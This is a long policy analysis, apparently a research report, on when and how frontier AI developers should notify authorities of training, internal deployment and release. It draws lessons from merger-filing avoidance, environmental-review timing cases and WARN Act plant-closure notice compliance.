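The merger evidence probably overstates how hard developers would work to avoid a notice that only informs officials. A merger filing usually delays the deal by a month and can lead the government to sue to block it. The evidence is therefore a closer guide to an AI notice that comes with a waiting period or that officials treat as a request for permission. There are also only a handful of frontier AI developers, so officials can get to know each of them, while the FTC handles thousands of mergers a year.

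The table ranks the triggers from most to least costly to avoid. The ranking applies to a law that counts previews as releases and large rentals as acquisitions but has no other protection against gaming.

| Trigger | Likely way around it | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| External release | Describe early customers as "testers" | High, because the developer cannot sell widely |
| Acquiring chips | Divide rentals among cloud companies, or use foreign affiliates | Moderate |
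| Start of training | Call the first weeks a trial, or train abroad | Moderate to low |
| Compute threshold | Split the run, build on an earlier model, or stop just below | Low, and falling as methods improve |
| Transfer of a model or company | Combine a licence with hiring | Low |
| Internal deployment | Call the use "testing" | Almost none |

External release ranks as the hardest trigger to avoid because a developer cannot serve millions of customers in secret. A developer might call a growing group of customers testers, but that becomes implausible once they pay for access or use the model in their own businesses. If the law did not cover previews, external release would rank several places lower.

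Suppliers keep records of chip purchases and rentals, but a developer could rent from four companies and stay below the reporting threshold at each. Training one model across separate clusters would, however, be difficult and expensive.

A duty to give notice before training depends on how the law defines the start of training. Suppose the company in the earlier example labels its first 20 days of pretraining a trial, likes the results, and continues from the saved copy. If it gives notice on day 20 and says that training starts the next day, nearly a third of pretraining is already over. A law can prevent this by defining the start as the first operation that contributes to the finished model's weights.

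A developer with data centres in several countries may be able to avoid the duty by booking a cluster abroad, which also moves the training out of the country. The duty should therefore apply to the company that decides to train, wherever the chips are. Germany's experience with Inflection suggests that local sales would be a poor test of which companies are covered, because a model has no sales before release. If a foreign developer escaped the earlier duties, the law could require it to supply the missing information before releasing the model in the country.

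Compute thresholds are harder to game than price thresholds in one way, because a developer that cuts training compute usually gets a worse model, while merging companies can lower the price and make up the difference with jobs and later payments. But developers can compensate for less training compute by building on an earlier model, training on a stronger model's outputs, or using more computation when the model runs. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below 10^26 FLOP, so avoiding that threshold need not mean giving up frontier capability.

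Internal use comes last because the developer decides whether to call the work testing or use, and no outsider sees it. What happens to the output is a better guide than the label. Engineers have tested the model if they discard its code after scoring it, but they have used the model if they put that code into the company's systems.

Only the low ranking of transfers is based on direct evidence, which comes from deals like Nvidia's. Anthropic's figures support the ranking of the compute threshold less directly. The other rankings are judgements, and chips and training could easily swap places for a developer that already owns enough chips abroad.

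### An anti-avoidance rule

Under American merger law's Rule 801.90, officials disregard any device that companies use to avoid the Act and determine the companies' duties by "applying the act and these rules to the substance of the transaction" (Code of Federal Regulations' *Transactions or devices for avoidance*, 2010).

HSF Kramer describes how investors in the 1980s tried to get around the Act so they could build up shares in a company before it learned of their plans. An investor who filed had to tell the company at the same time, so some had an investment bank buy shares and hold them until the investor was ready to take them over. The government argued that the banks were acting as the investors' agents and obtained settlements, including $750,000 from Donald Trump in 1988. These investors apparently wanted to avoid disclosure to the company more than antitrust review. Keeping AI notices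 confidential would give developers one less reason to avoid filing.

In 2016 Toshiba needed money from the sale of its medical business before its financial year ended on 31 March, which left no time for a merger review. Canon paid $6.1 billion for a nonvoting share and options to buy the business, while a company created for the deal held the voting shares. Canon used the options in December, after filing and getting clearance. The agencies argued that it had effectively owned the business since March, because it bore all the risk of a fall in value and would receive any gain. Canon and Toshiba paid $2.5 million each in penalties, together less than 0.1 per cent of the price.

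After that case, FTC staff proposed a test of whether the benefit behind a deal's structure comes from avoiding or delaying the filing. Toshiba understandably wanted the money quickly, but it could get the money in time only by not waiting for review. A structure that saves tax for reasons unrelated to the filing passes the test, even if it also removes the need to file.

Wollmann's appendix says the Act forbids companies to manipulate a deal's value to avoid notification, but the FTC reads the law more narrowly. Under that reading, a buyer that really spends less than the threshold has not broken the rule, even if it meant to avoid review, because the deal's substance matches its form. Many of the deals that cluster below the threshold may therefore be lawful.

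An AI version of the rule could read: "The authority shall disregard any arrangement whose main benefit to the developer comes from avoiding or delaying notice." Under a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a developer that stopped a run at 9 × 10^25 and used the resulting model would owe no notice. If it stopped there only so that a subsidiary could continue the run, the authority would treat the two parts as one run. The authority would often have to prove why the developer chose an arrangement, which is difficult without internal documents or help from employees. The rule therefore works best as a backstop against tricks that the legislature did not foresee.

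### Adding linked steps together

Adding up linked steps is easier because nobody has to prove intent. The merger threshold applies to everything the buyer will hold after the deal, according to Morrison Foerster's *FTC Announces Updated HSR Filing Thresholds for 2026* (2026). If a company holds $100 million of another's shares and buys $40 million more, it must count the full $140 million, which is above the minimum threshold. A Senate bill on housing would go further and treat all residential property a buyer acquires in a calendar year as a single acquisition.

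An AI law could require a developer to count the training of a model together with the training of any earlier model it builds on, whichever affiliate did the work. That would cover training split into separate runs or among subsidiaries, and the European Union already counts a model's compute cumulatively. The law could also add up all the chips a developer and its affiliates bought or rented from any supplier over 12 months. Environmental agencies face a similar problem when someone divides a project into segments, as do labour authorities when an employer staggers layoffs.

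If the law adds together too much compute, this remedy will also cover companies that were not trying to avoid the notice requirement. A small firm that fine-tunes a published frontier model should not have to give notice of frontier training just because the original developer used a lot of compute. The law could count the earlier compute only when the same developer or an affiliate trained both models, or when the later developer adds a substantial amount of its own.

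### Powers to call in what falls below the threshold

An authority with a call-in power can review a deal, or demand notice of it, even if the deal does not meet the ordinary threshold. The European Commission tried to use an existing law this way after Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, agreed in 2020 to buy Grail, a developer of cancer blood tests, for about $7 billion. Grail had no European sales, so the deal met neither the EU's thresholds nor those of any member state.

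Article 22 of the EU's merger law lets member states refer deals to the Commission. In March 2021 the Commission began encouraging referrals of deals below national thresholds. Wollmann lists this change among the responses to unreported mergers. France referred the Illumina deal, and several other countries joined. Illumina completed the purchase in August 2021, during the Commission's review. The Commission prohibited the merger in 2022 and fined Illumina €432 million in 2023 for closing early.

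In September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission should not have accepted the Illumina-Grail case, because a member state could not refer a deal that its own authority had no power to review under national law. The Commission then withdrew its decisions, including the fine, but Illumina had already separated from Grail, nearly three years after buying it. The seven member states that had asked the Commission to review Microsoft's deal with Inflection also withdrew their requests.

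The court did not object to call-in powers as such. Italy, Denmark and several other member states let their authorities review some deals below the usual thresholds. In 2024 Italy used this power to refer Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an AI software company, to the Commission, which cleared it. Nvidia nevertheless challenged the referral in court, so these powers leave companies less certain than a fixed threshold would.

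An AI law should therefore create the power expressly and limit it. The law could let the authority require notice of any model or planned step below the threshold if the authority has stated reasons to expect a risk of severe harm. The developer would have a fixed time to respond, and the authority would have to act within, say, six months of learning about the model. The Commission's power to designate models below 10^25 FLOP is already somewhat similar, but it does not cover planned steps such as internal deployment.

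A call-in power helps only if officials know which models to call in. They would learn this from regular reports on a developer's most capable models, regardless of training compute, especially if the developer added a sentence on how it planned to use each one.

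## When is notice early enough to matter? Evidence from environmental review

A developer can comply with a notice duty and still send the notice after its plans have become too expensive to change. American courts have dealt with a similar problem for five decades under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969. Before a federal agency takes a major action that would significantly affect the environment, it must publish an environmental impact statement describing the likely effects and the alternatives. If the agency is unsure whether the effects would be significant, it first writes a shorter environmental assessment to find out.

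Like a notice duty, the Act is procedural, so an agency that has studied the harm properly is allowed to cause it. The study can affect the decision only if officials read it while they are still willing to choose something else. But until the agency has a definite plan, it has nothing to study.

### Too early: no proposal to study

*Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976) limited how early the duty to prepare an environmental impact statement can attach. Environmental groups wanted the Interior Department to prepare one statement on coal development across the Northern Great Plains. The department had written statements for individual mining plans and for its national leasing programme, and it had studied the region's environment, but it had no regional plan. The U.S. Supreme Court held that it owed no regional statement, because without a plan nobody could predict how much mining would occur there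 or compare the alternatives.

The appeals court had tried to make agencies start their statements sooner. Its test weighed how likely and how close a programme was, how much information was available, how far the agency was committing itself, and how severe the effects would be. The Supreme Court rejected this test because the Act already requires the statement at a set point, when the agency makes a recommendation or report on a proposal. Agencies still had to consider the environment while a proposal took shape, but courts could not intervene until the proposal was finished.

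Justice Marshall, dissenting in part, thought the ruling left courts with a poor remedy because they could order an impact statement only after the basic decision, which would invite officials to justify a choice they had already made. *NEPA Off the Top* (1976), a commentary in the *Environmental Law Reporter*, also criticized the ruling for undercutting efforts to bring environmental concerns deeper into policy making.

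A fixed event is still the better trigger for an AI law, because a developer has to know in advance when to file, and it could argue for months about the four factors. But with a fixed event, an agency can postpone its duty by keeping its intentions informal, and a company can do the same by leaving a training plan officially undecided. The four factors are more useful to a legislature choosing which event to use.

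### Too late: a signed agreement

The Ninth Circuit's *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000) shows the opposite error. The Makah, a tribe in Washington state, wanted to resume hunting gray whales after a 70-year break and needed a quota from the International Whaling Commission. In March 1996 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) signed an agreement to request the quota and help manage the hunt. It published a draft environmental assessment 17 months later. In October 1997 it signed a nearly identical agreement, and four days later it issued the final assessment, which found no significant impact. The commission began meeting the next day and approved the quota.

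The judges ruled two to one that the assessment came too late. An agency has to finish its assessment before making any "irreversible and irretrievable commitment of resources", and NOAA made one when it signed the first agreement. If the assessment had found serious harm, NOAA might have had to break its contract. NOAA could have avoided the problem by making its promise conditional on the result. The majority accepted that officials need not be neutral and that an agency may identify a preferred option before it finishes its review.

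Judge Kleinfeld dissented. He thought the government could still change its mind, because the tribe could not hunt until the commission had approved a quota and further regulation had followed. If the commission had refused, the government would have wasted its money on an assessment that ran to 200 pages with appendices. He also pointed out that the majority had found no error in the assessment itself. He warned that if courts looked for evidence of a prior preference, agencies would keep that evidence out of their files.

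The majority gives the better account of how organisations behave, though Kleinfeld may well have been right that the government could legally have withdrawn. After working with the tribe for so long, officials had a strong reason not to find a problem, and they had warned in their own assessment that appearing to withdraw support would cause a controversy. The agencies then wrote a new assessment, as the court had ordered, and again found no significant impact. In a later appeal, the court required a full impact statement. This history fits the view that a review rarely changes minds after a commitment, but it is also what we would expect if the agencies honestly considered the hunt harmless.

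### Keeping the power to refuse

In *Conner v. Burford* (1988), the same court had to decide when an oil and gas lease commits the government. The Justice Department's *Sun Exploration and Production Company v. Hodel*, a brief from a later stage of the case, describes just over 700 leases on about 1.3 million acres of two national forests in Montana. Officials had issued all of them without an impact statement.

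Fifty-seven of the leases barred the company from using any of the surface without further approval, and about 500 others did so for part of the land. On the rest of the land, the government could impose reasonable conditions on drilling but could not forbid it altogether. The court required an impact statement only where the government had given up its power to refuse drilling.

The government objected that nobody could predict at the leasing stage where companies would drill, or how much. The judges replied that the agency could sell leases that kept its power to refuse drilling, and do the study later. This is probably the most useful idea for AI law in the environmental cases, because it lets an authority wait for better information instead of forecasting when a step is easy to undo.

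According to the National Academies, a federal appeals court in Washington had already reached a similar result in 1983, requiring review before leasing unless the government reserved complete power to prevent any disturbance of the surface. A National Academies committee recommended that every onshore lease let officials stop further activity if serious harm became likely and stopping was worth the cost. Companies would receive compensation for their direct costs, which makes the power more credible because officials may hesitate to use it if a company would lose its whole investment.

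The courts did not apply this idea consistently. In the same case, the Ninth Circuit required wildlife officials to use the best information available to assess the danger to endangered species from every stage of drilling, even though every lease let the government block activities that threatened those species. Another appeals court had upheld leasing without an impact statement in 1987 because the development plans were not concrete enough to study. Judges have therefore disagreed about whether agencies should wait for a plan or work with whatever information exists.

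### Splitting a project into parts

An agency can also avoid a full review by approving a project one piece at a time, a practice lawyers call segmentation. In the Ninth Circuit's *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985), the Forest Service had planned a gravel road into a roadless part of an Idaho forest so companies could reach the timber. It assessed and approved the road in February 1981, then assessed two timber sales separately, in November 1981 and June 1982. Each assessment found no significant impact, and none considered the road and the sales together.

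In *Thomas v. Peterson*, the court required a single impact statement on the combined effects of a road and timber sales before the Forest Service could approve the road. Hapke (1985) identifies the case as the first appellate ruling on federal rules about connected actions. As with linked steps in merger law, nobody had to prove why the agency had separated the two. The Ninth Circuit later explained in *Metcalf* that a road, once built, favours timber sales that officials might have rejected if they had considered the whole project at the start.

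A large data centre can have the same effect as the road. A company that has bought 20,000 chips loses money every day they stand idle, so it will be reluctant to cancel a training run, whatever it learns about the model. Training, internal use and release can also each look like a small addition to what the company has already done. A notice of training should therefore include the uses the developer already has in mind for the finished model.

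### When a conditional promise is a commitment

*Metcalf* suggested that NOAA could have protected itself with a conditional promise. *Save Tara v. City of W. Hollywood* (2008), a California Supreme Court case under the state's environmental review law, shows that a condition may not be enough. Officials should prepare a report "as early as feasible" but "late enough to provide meaningful information" under that law's guidelines.

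In 2004 the city of West Hollywood agreed to convey a historic property to developers who planned about 35 homes for older people on low incomes. The agreement depended on compliance with the environmental law, so the city argued that it had not yet approved anything. The court looked at the city's other actions. The city had promised a $1 million loan, and the developers could spend an estimated $475,000 of it before the review. Officials had told residents that a federal grant for the project created an obligation. Staff had already rejected other uses of the site, such as a park or a library, and the housing manager had told the council that its vote would "commit the city as long as the developer delivers".

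Together, these acts amounted to approval, and the city should have completed its environmental report first. By the time of the ruling, the city had finished a report, and nobody had challenged its contents in court. The judges still ordered the city to cancel its approvals and reconsider them in light of the report.

CP&DR, a California planning publication, reports that West Hollywood's city attorney called the standard "completely vague" and insisted that a conditional agreement is not a commitment. The standard is hard to apply in advance, but without it an agency could spend the money, start moving tenants out and rule out the alternatives before studying any of them.

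AI developers make similar commitments before a launch, such as promising customers a date and signing contracts with partners. A clause making those contracts subject to government review would help, but the company would still have a strong incentive to treat the review as a formality. A law could require notice before the first binding promise of access, which for a large launch may come well before the release.

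### Federal law since 2025

The federal rules on timing are weaker now than when the courts decided *Metcalf* and *Thomas*. Both decisions drew on regulations of the White House Council on Environmental Quality, including an instruction to begin review "at the earliest possible time". The council withdrew all its regulations under the Act in April 2025, leaving each agency to follow its own procedures. The Act itself still requires an impact statement to identify irreversible commitments of resources.

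In May 2025, the Supreme Court narrowed the scope of environmental review in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The case concerned a railway in Utah that would carry oil. The justices held 8–0 that the federal board approving the line did not have to study the drilling that would supply the oil or the refining that would follow (Buffa, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025, *US Supreme Court Clarifies Scope of Review Under NEPA*).

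Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) summarises the general rule that agencies get substantial deference and need not assess separate projects to which their own might lead. *Thomas* may still hold, because the Forest Service controlled both the road and the timber sales, whereas the railway board in *Seven County* had no authority over oil wells. An agency that splits up its own project may therefore still lose in court, though judges will probably give it more freedom to decide where one project ends and the next begins.

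Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* adds that a court can find a violation and still leave the approval in force while the agency does more analysis. This strengthens Marshall's worry about late remedies, because construction could continue during the review that was supposed to inform it. A Cato Institute article, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, notes that the Supreme Court has never ruled in favour of a challenger under the Act, so the decisions that enforce early review come from lower courts.

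An AI law could avoid this weakness by stating the consequence of a late notice. For example, it could require a developer that started using a model internally without giving notice to suspend that use until the authority has received the notice and the usual notice period has passed.

### How long reviews take, and whether they change anything

In 2020 the Council on Environmental Quality published figures for 1,276 impact statements that agencies completed between 2010 and 2018. Reviews took an average of 4.5 years from formal announcement to final decision, with a median of 3.5 years. A quarter took less than 2.2 years, and a quarter took more than six. In 2023 Congress set a two-year limit for full statements, with extensions allowed.

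Most reviews are much shorter. Fleischman and colleagues examined 33,976 Forest Service decisions from 2005 to 2018 in *US Forest Service Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act* (2020). Only 1.9 per cent involved a full impact statement, while 82.3 per cent fell into categories that the agency exempts from detailed study. The median review took 131 days.

Neither set of figures isolates the effect of the Act. Large and controversial projects take longer for many reasons, including design changes and lack of money. The council also started counting at the formal announcement, so an agency that did much of its work beforehand would appear faster without having decided any sooner.

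The evidence on whether reviews change decisions is thinner. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that most agencies did not routinely track what their reviews cost, and that information about the benefits was largely qualitative. Even a count of projects that changed during review would not measure the effect of review, because an agency might have changed them anyway, or might have dropped its worst ideas early because it expected a review. To measure the effect of timing, researchers would need to compare similar projects reviewed at different stages, ideally where the agency did not choose the stage. The court cases show how late review can fail, but they cannot provide that comparison or show how often late review fails, because people sue mainly over projects that went badly.

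A notice to an AI authority has to be a short document about what the developer already knows, because a full review like those in environmental law would take too long. In the worked example, 260 days pass between the approval of the plan and the release of the model. An average impact statement would take more than six times as long. Even the Forest Service's median review, if it started when the plan was approved, would last until day 71, after pretraining had ended.

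### Where an AI developer becomes committed

Environmental review law binds public agencies, while an AI notice duty would bind private companies. An agency must consider alternatives and answer to the public, and a court can set its decision aside. A company has no general duty to consider whether society would prefer a different model, and notice alone does not stop it from proceeding. Private companies stood to gain in the coal and oil cases, but the law applied to the government's decision to let them proceed. Early notice to an AI authority alone will therefore change less than early review within an agency, unless the authority has other powers or the company wants to stay on good terms with it. The courts' experience of how commitments build up still applies, because companies also become attached to plans they have paid for.

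A chip order does not commit the developer to a particular model, and the developer can still rent out or sell the chips. As in *Kleppe*, officials would have no definite plan to examine.

Starting to train is a firmer commitment, but the developer can still stop the run, save a copy and resume later. If each of the 20,000 chips in the example costs $2 an hour, training costs $960,000 a day, so abandoning the run would waste about $13 million on day 14 and $86 million on day 90. A week's pause to answer an official's questions would cost about $6.7 million, or less if the company had other work for the chips. These sums would rarely prevent a company from stopping in an emergency, but they would make it less receptive to a vague concern.

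First internal use is the earliest point when the model can have effects the company cannot undo. The company can withdraw access in minutes, but the model may already have written code that runs elsewhere in the company, produced training data for its successor or attacked an outside system. How much is irreversible depends on the model's permissions.

Releases also vary in how reversible they are. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can switch it off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, although that does not undo any harm users have already done. Publishing the weights is the one step that is plainly irreversible.

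First internal use is therefore the most important deadline for most models, and for models with open weights, publication is also a deadline. The table shows how much time each trigger would leave before internal use begins on day 90, if notice arrived on the day of the triggering event.

| Trigger | Day | Time before internal use | Training compute already spent | What the authority would know |
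|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company approves the plan | −60 | 150 days | None | Planned compute, data, dates and security, with a rough forecast of capability |
| Training starts | 0 | 90 days | None | The same, with a settled design and perhaps more results from small trial runs |
| The model passes 10^25 FLOP | 14 | 76 days | 9% | The first measurements, which officials can compare with the forecast |
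| The model passes 10^26 FLOP | About 145 | 55 days too late | 93% | Detailed test results and almost eight weeks' experience of internal use |
| 30 days before release | 170 | 80 days too late | 100% | Tests of the finished model, most of its safeguards and 80 days' experience of internal use |

The authority always learns more by waiting, but not at a steady rate. Waiting from day −60 to day 14 would use up 74 days and add little beyond trial results and some early measurements. If the authority is going to rely on a forecast anyway, it might as well have the forecast when the company approves the plan. The next large gain comes on day 69, when pretraining ends and the company can test what the model does. That leaves 21 days before internal use. By day 145 the authority would know far more, but it could no longer influence the decision to start using the model.

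The federal rule quoted in *Metcalf* addressed a similar trade-off. For projects that agencies carried out themselves, it required a statement at the "go-no go" stage and let the agency supplement it later. An AI developer could similarly send a short notice when it approves the plan and add its test results before internal use. In the example, the developer could spend two weeks testing the model after pretraining and send the results on day 83, a week before its staff start using it.

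A developer that did not want to wait for the tests could use the approach of the Montana leases. It could let staff try the model on day 69 as long as the model had no internet access and could not change training code, weights or safety monitors, and nobody put its output into the company's systems. The fuller notice would then be due before the company lifted any of those limits.

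## What does notice give away and cost, and do firms give it? Evidence from plant-closure law

A developer that gives notice before it commits to a step is usually disclosing plans that are still secret, and it may fear what will happen if they leak. American employers had the same fear about plant closures, because workers who learn that a factory will close may leave early, and lenders may refuse the money that could have kept it open. Congress required notice anyway in 1988, and researchers have since measured how many employers give it and what it costs them.

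### What the Act requires

The U.S. *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act* generally covers businesses with at least 100 full-time employees. An employer must give 60 days' written notice before it closes a site, or a unit within one, if at least 50 full-time workers will lose their jobs. It must give the same notice before laying off at least 500 workers at one site, or at least 50 if they make up at least a third of the workforce there.

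The employer notifies the union (or each worker, if there is no union), the state office that helps laid-off workers, and the chief elected official of the local government.

Smaller layoffs at the same site within 90 days count together, unless the employer shows that they had separate causes and were not an attempt to evade the Act. For example, if a company with 150 employees lays off 20 people three times in 90 days, it has laid off 60 people, or 40 per cent of its workforce, and should have given them notice. Placing the burden of proof on the employer makes sense because it has the records. An AI law that counts linked training runs together could place the same burden on the developer.

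No agency enforces the Act. Workers who did not get notice can sue for back pay and benefits for each day of missing notice, up to 60 days. An employer that fails to notify the local government can owe that government up to $500 a day, unless the employer pays the workers what it owes them within three weeks. Courts cannot stop the closure.

### When an employer may give less notice

The Act makes exceptions for natural disasters, for business circumstances that the employer could not reasonably foresee, and for a "faltering company" trying to save itself. An unforeseeable circumstance is typically something sudden and outside the employer's control, such as a major customer cancelling a contract.

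The faltering-company exception matters most here because it covers cases where the notice itself could cause the closure. eCFR's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification* (1989), the Labor Department's rules under the Act, sets four conditions. The employer must have been actively seeking money or business when notice was due. It must have had a realistic chance of getting it, and the amount must have been enough to avoid or postpone the shutdown. The employer must also have reasonably believed that notice would drive the lender or customer away.

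Under the rules, this exception should be "narrowly construed". It applies to closures but not to mass layoffs, and a company with cash elsewhere cannot claim it based on the finances of one struggling plant. Under all three exceptions, the employer must prove that the exception applies, give as much notice as is practicable, and briefly explain why the notice is late. In a disaster, notice may come after the job losses.

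### Do employers give notice?

Many firms do not give the required notice. *Dislocated Workers* (Morra, 1993), testimony to a Senate subcommittee, reports a Government Accountability Office review of 149 closures in 11 states in 1990 that appeared to fall under the Act. Employers had filed no notice with state offices for 54 per cent of them. In a separate national sample of 397 notices, 29 per cent gave workers less than 60 days.

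GAO's *The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act* (2003) found much the same for the whole country in 2001. Employers gave notice of only 717 of the 1,974 closures and layoffs that appeared to require it, or 36 per cent. The rate was 46 per cent for closures and 26 per cent for layoffs. GAO could not check every legal condition, so some employers that gave no notice may not have owed it. Yet states received 5,349 notices that year, far more than the number of covered events. Employers found the thresholds confusing, and some seem to have filed to be safe.

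Other firms paid workers instead of warning them, or asked them to sign away their right to notice, sometimes in exchange for severance pay. According to the National Law Review, one such approach "effectively zeros out" any damages. The workers get money, but the state office may hear nothing until they have left and are harder to reach. An AI authority would be in the state office's position, so an AI law should not let developers pay to skip notice.

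Some employers also space out their layoffs, which can be legal (Parker Poe, *WARN Act Does Not Prohibit Employers From Spacing Layoffs*). A company with 150 employees could lay off 40 in January and another 40 in May, more than half its workforce, without notifying anyone. Lawyers told GAO about similar practices, but their accounts do not show how common these are.

For years it was unclear whether the Act increased notice at all. Addison and Blackburn (1994), in *The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act*, compared surveys of workers who lost jobs in 1983–88, when notice was voluntary, with surveys covering 1989–91. They found at most a small effect, and attributed it partly to the many employers and layoffs the Act does not cover.

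*Advance Layoff Notice Provision and the WARN Act* (Fallick, Jacobs and Krolikowski, 2024) extended the same kind of survey data to 2022, with about 45,000 displaced workers. The share who had at least 30 days' written notice rose from about 9 per cent in 1990–91 to about 20 per cent in 1992–93, and stayed near that level. The increase occurred across the country, as expected from a federal law. Fallick and colleagues suspect that employers did not know the rules at first, or doubted that anyone would enforce them. Lawsuits began to rise in 1991, which fits that explanation but does not prove it.

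In the same study, state laws that covered more employers had no discernible effect on how many workers got notice. But when New York raised its notice period from 60 to 90 days in 2009, the median notice employers gave rose by about the same amount. *A Word of WARN-ing* (Malik and Rabier, 2025) is more positive about state laws, and estimates that they raised the chance of getting at least 30 days' notice by about 4 percentage points. It may be easier to get more warning from employers who already comply than to get any from those who do not. An AI authority could tell each frontier developer the rules in person, so it would have to worry less about developers not knowing the rules and more about enforcing them.

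### What notice costs the firm and gains for others

Writing the notice is cheap. In GAO's 1993 survey of employers that had given notice, 61 per cent spent less than $500 on it. However, 29 per cent reported lower productivity afterwards, and some linked this to lower motivation, more paid leave or people leaving early. For the 2003 report, GAO interviewed 23 employers, and 17 had seen workers resign after getting notice. Only two called this a hardship, and two had experienced sabotage. These figures probably understate the harm to employers, because those that feared it most may not have given notice and so would not have been surveyed.

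Cederlöf, Fredriksson and colleagues (2024), in *Mandatory notice and layoff, job search, and efficiency*, measured both sides in Sweden, where collective agreements entitle many workers over 55 to longer notice. Workers just above and just below 55 are otherwise similar, so a sudden difference between them is good evidence of the effect of longer notice.

The older workers spent less time out of work and found better-paid jobs. Excluding severance pay, which only moves money from the firm to the worker, they gained about 1.16 months' wages. But notified workers produced roughly a third less, which cost 0.49 of a month's wages, and firms kept some people longer than was efficient, which cost another 0.38. The net gain was 0.29 of a month's wages, though given the margin of error, the true figure could be zero or negative.

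The study also explains why voluntary notice may fall short even when notice is worthwhile. The firm loses output, while the worker and the next employer benefit. An AI developer has a similar reason to keep quiet about a risky internal deployment, since any leak would harm the developer while the benefits of preparation would go mostly to other people. Swedish firms often paid larger severance instead of giving longer notice. The information helped workers find better jobs, but the extra money did not raise their later wages and lengthened their time out of work.

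Notices can also be useful when combined. For *Advance Layoff Notices and Aggregate Job Loss*, Krolikowski and Lunsford (2022) collected about 75,000 WARN notices from 33 states. When the number of affected workers rose, unemployment claims tended to rise too, most strongly over the next two months. The notices improved national unemployment forecasts even though they covered only about 2 per cent of initial claims. An AI authority would have too few notices for statistics like these, but it might still see if three developers planned to give agents control of their training code in the same quarter.

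Before 2020, almost two-thirds of notices gave between 40 and 80 days' warning. When the economy changed suddenly, the vast majority of notices in 2020 and 2021 gave about zero, and employers often cited unforeseeable circumstances. An exception meant for a few companies can suspend the whole duty if one event lets every company claim it.

### What an AI notice could reveal

Belfield's list of sensitive items concerns notice before training, but each trigger would expose something different.

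| Trigger | Most sensitive information | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring chips | The site, its capacity and its suppliers | Foreign governments choosing a target; investors trading suppliers' shares |
| Start of training | Dates, data and methods | Rivals planning their own models |
| Compute threshold | The size of the run | Rivals who later compare it with the model's performance to judge the developer's efficiency |
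| Internal deployment | What the model can do, what it can change, and how staff monitor it | Thieves deciding whether to steal it; foreign governments; rivals tempted to race |
| External release | The launch date, early customers and unrepaired flaws | Investors, rivals and hackers |
| Transfer of a model or company | The price, the buyer and how the weights will travel | Investors and rival bidders; thieves during the handover |

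Notice before internal deployment is the most dangerous to leak, because a thief could learn from it that a powerful model exists, what it is good for and where its defences are weak. The danger also lasts longer than with other leaks, such as a launch date, which is worthless to rivals after the launch. A description of the monitoring stays sensitive for as long as the company uses that monitoring.

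Plant-closure notices have to reach the workers, who need to find new jobs. With AI, usually only the authority and a few defenders need the warning, so the notice can be confidential, as merger filings are. Confidentiality would also remove most of the case for a faltering-company exception, because a startup that needs investors to survive could tell the authority about its plans without telling the investors. Officials would need to be barred from trading on what they learn.

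The authority could also avoid holding the most sensitive details, so that a spy who broke in would find much less. Under the WARN rules, an employer may send the state a short notice with the site, a contact, the date and the number of workers affected. It keeps the rest of the information on site, and if it cannot produce it on request, the law treats it as having failed to give notice. An AI developer could similarly send the authority the model's name, the planned step and the date, and keep test results and security plans on site for inspectors.

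But complete secrecy would make the duty hard to evaluate. GAO could count missing WARN notices because states shared their files and the government kept separate data on layoffs. An AI authority should therefore publish how many notices it received, how many came late and which exceptions developers claimed. An auditor with access to developers' records could count the notices that developers never sent. Because the field has so few companies, the authority might have to publish only yearly totals, after a delay, to keep readers from guessing which company filed each notice.

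### Exceptions that AI developers would want

A developer might want to bring its launch forward when a rival releases a model without warning. The rival's release is ordinary competition, even though it is outside the developer's control. If it excused late notice, one early launch could free every other developer from the duty within days, much as the pandemic did for employers. A better solution is conditional notice, which the WARN rules allow when a definite event, such as the loss of a major contract, would lead to a closure. A developer could tell the authority on 1 March that it would release a finished model early if a rival launched first. With a 21-day notice period, it could respond from 22 March. The law would have to limit this to a named model that is ready for testing, or developers would keep a conditional notice on file for every model they own. The WARN rules already reject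 "rolling notice", in which an employer sends routine warnings, whether or not a layoff is coming, to evade the duty.

The law could limit an exception for urgent security fixes to changes that close an identified flaw without adding capabilities or permissions. It could also require the developer to report the fix within 24 hours and keep a copy of the old version, so that officials could check whether the fix did more than the developer said.

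An unplanned jump in capability is the closest match to an unforeseeable circumstance. Suppose engineers have been using a model as a coding assistant, and on day 110 they discover that it can plan and run research by itself. The developer could not have given notice of this in January, but it does not have to use the new ability right away. The exception should excuse only what happened before the discovery. The developer would notify the authority within a day and give the model no new tasks or permissions until the normal notice period ended. A developer that had predicted the jump in internal documents could not claim the exception.

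In each case, the developer should have to prove that the exception applies and give its reasons at the time, because an explanation written months later, after something has gone wrong, is much less credible.

### What penalty would be enough?

The WARN Act shows how a penalty can look serious and still fail to deter. Suppose an employer plans to close a plant in 60 days, which usually contain 42 working days, and its workers produce as much as they earn. If notice would cut their output by 37 per cent, the Swedish study's average estimate, the employer saves about 15.5 days' pay per worker by not giving it. If the workers sue and win, most courts would award them 42 days' pay. The employer therefore saves money on average by staying silent if the chance of having to pay is below about 37 per cent. This calculation leaves out benefits, lawyers' fees and reputation. In the Act's early years,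 the chance of a lawsuit was low. GAO's figures imply about 80 covered closures without notice in 11 states in 1990 alone, while GAO knew of only 66 lawsuits nationwide by December 1992.

Lawyers told GAO that workers hesitated to sue because of the cost, and local officials worried about appearing hostile to business. GAO's *Dislocated Workers* (1993) suggested that Congress consider letting the Labor Department enforce the Act, but Congress never gave it that power. Private suits would work even less well for AI, because a missing notice does not cost any particular person a fixed number of days' pay. An AI law should therefore put an agency in charge of enforcement from the start.

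Daily fines in current and recent American proposals look small compared with a large developer's revenue. The table uses an assumed revenue of $10 billion a year, or about $27.4 million a day.

| Law or bill | Penalty | Time the developer needs to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, no current disclosure statement | $1,000 a day | 3 seconds |
| FRONTIER Act, no current disclosure statement | $10,000 a day | 32 seconds |
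| Secure AI Act, no access for testing | At least $100,000 a day | 5 minutes |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act of 2024 | Up to $1 million a day | 53 minutes |
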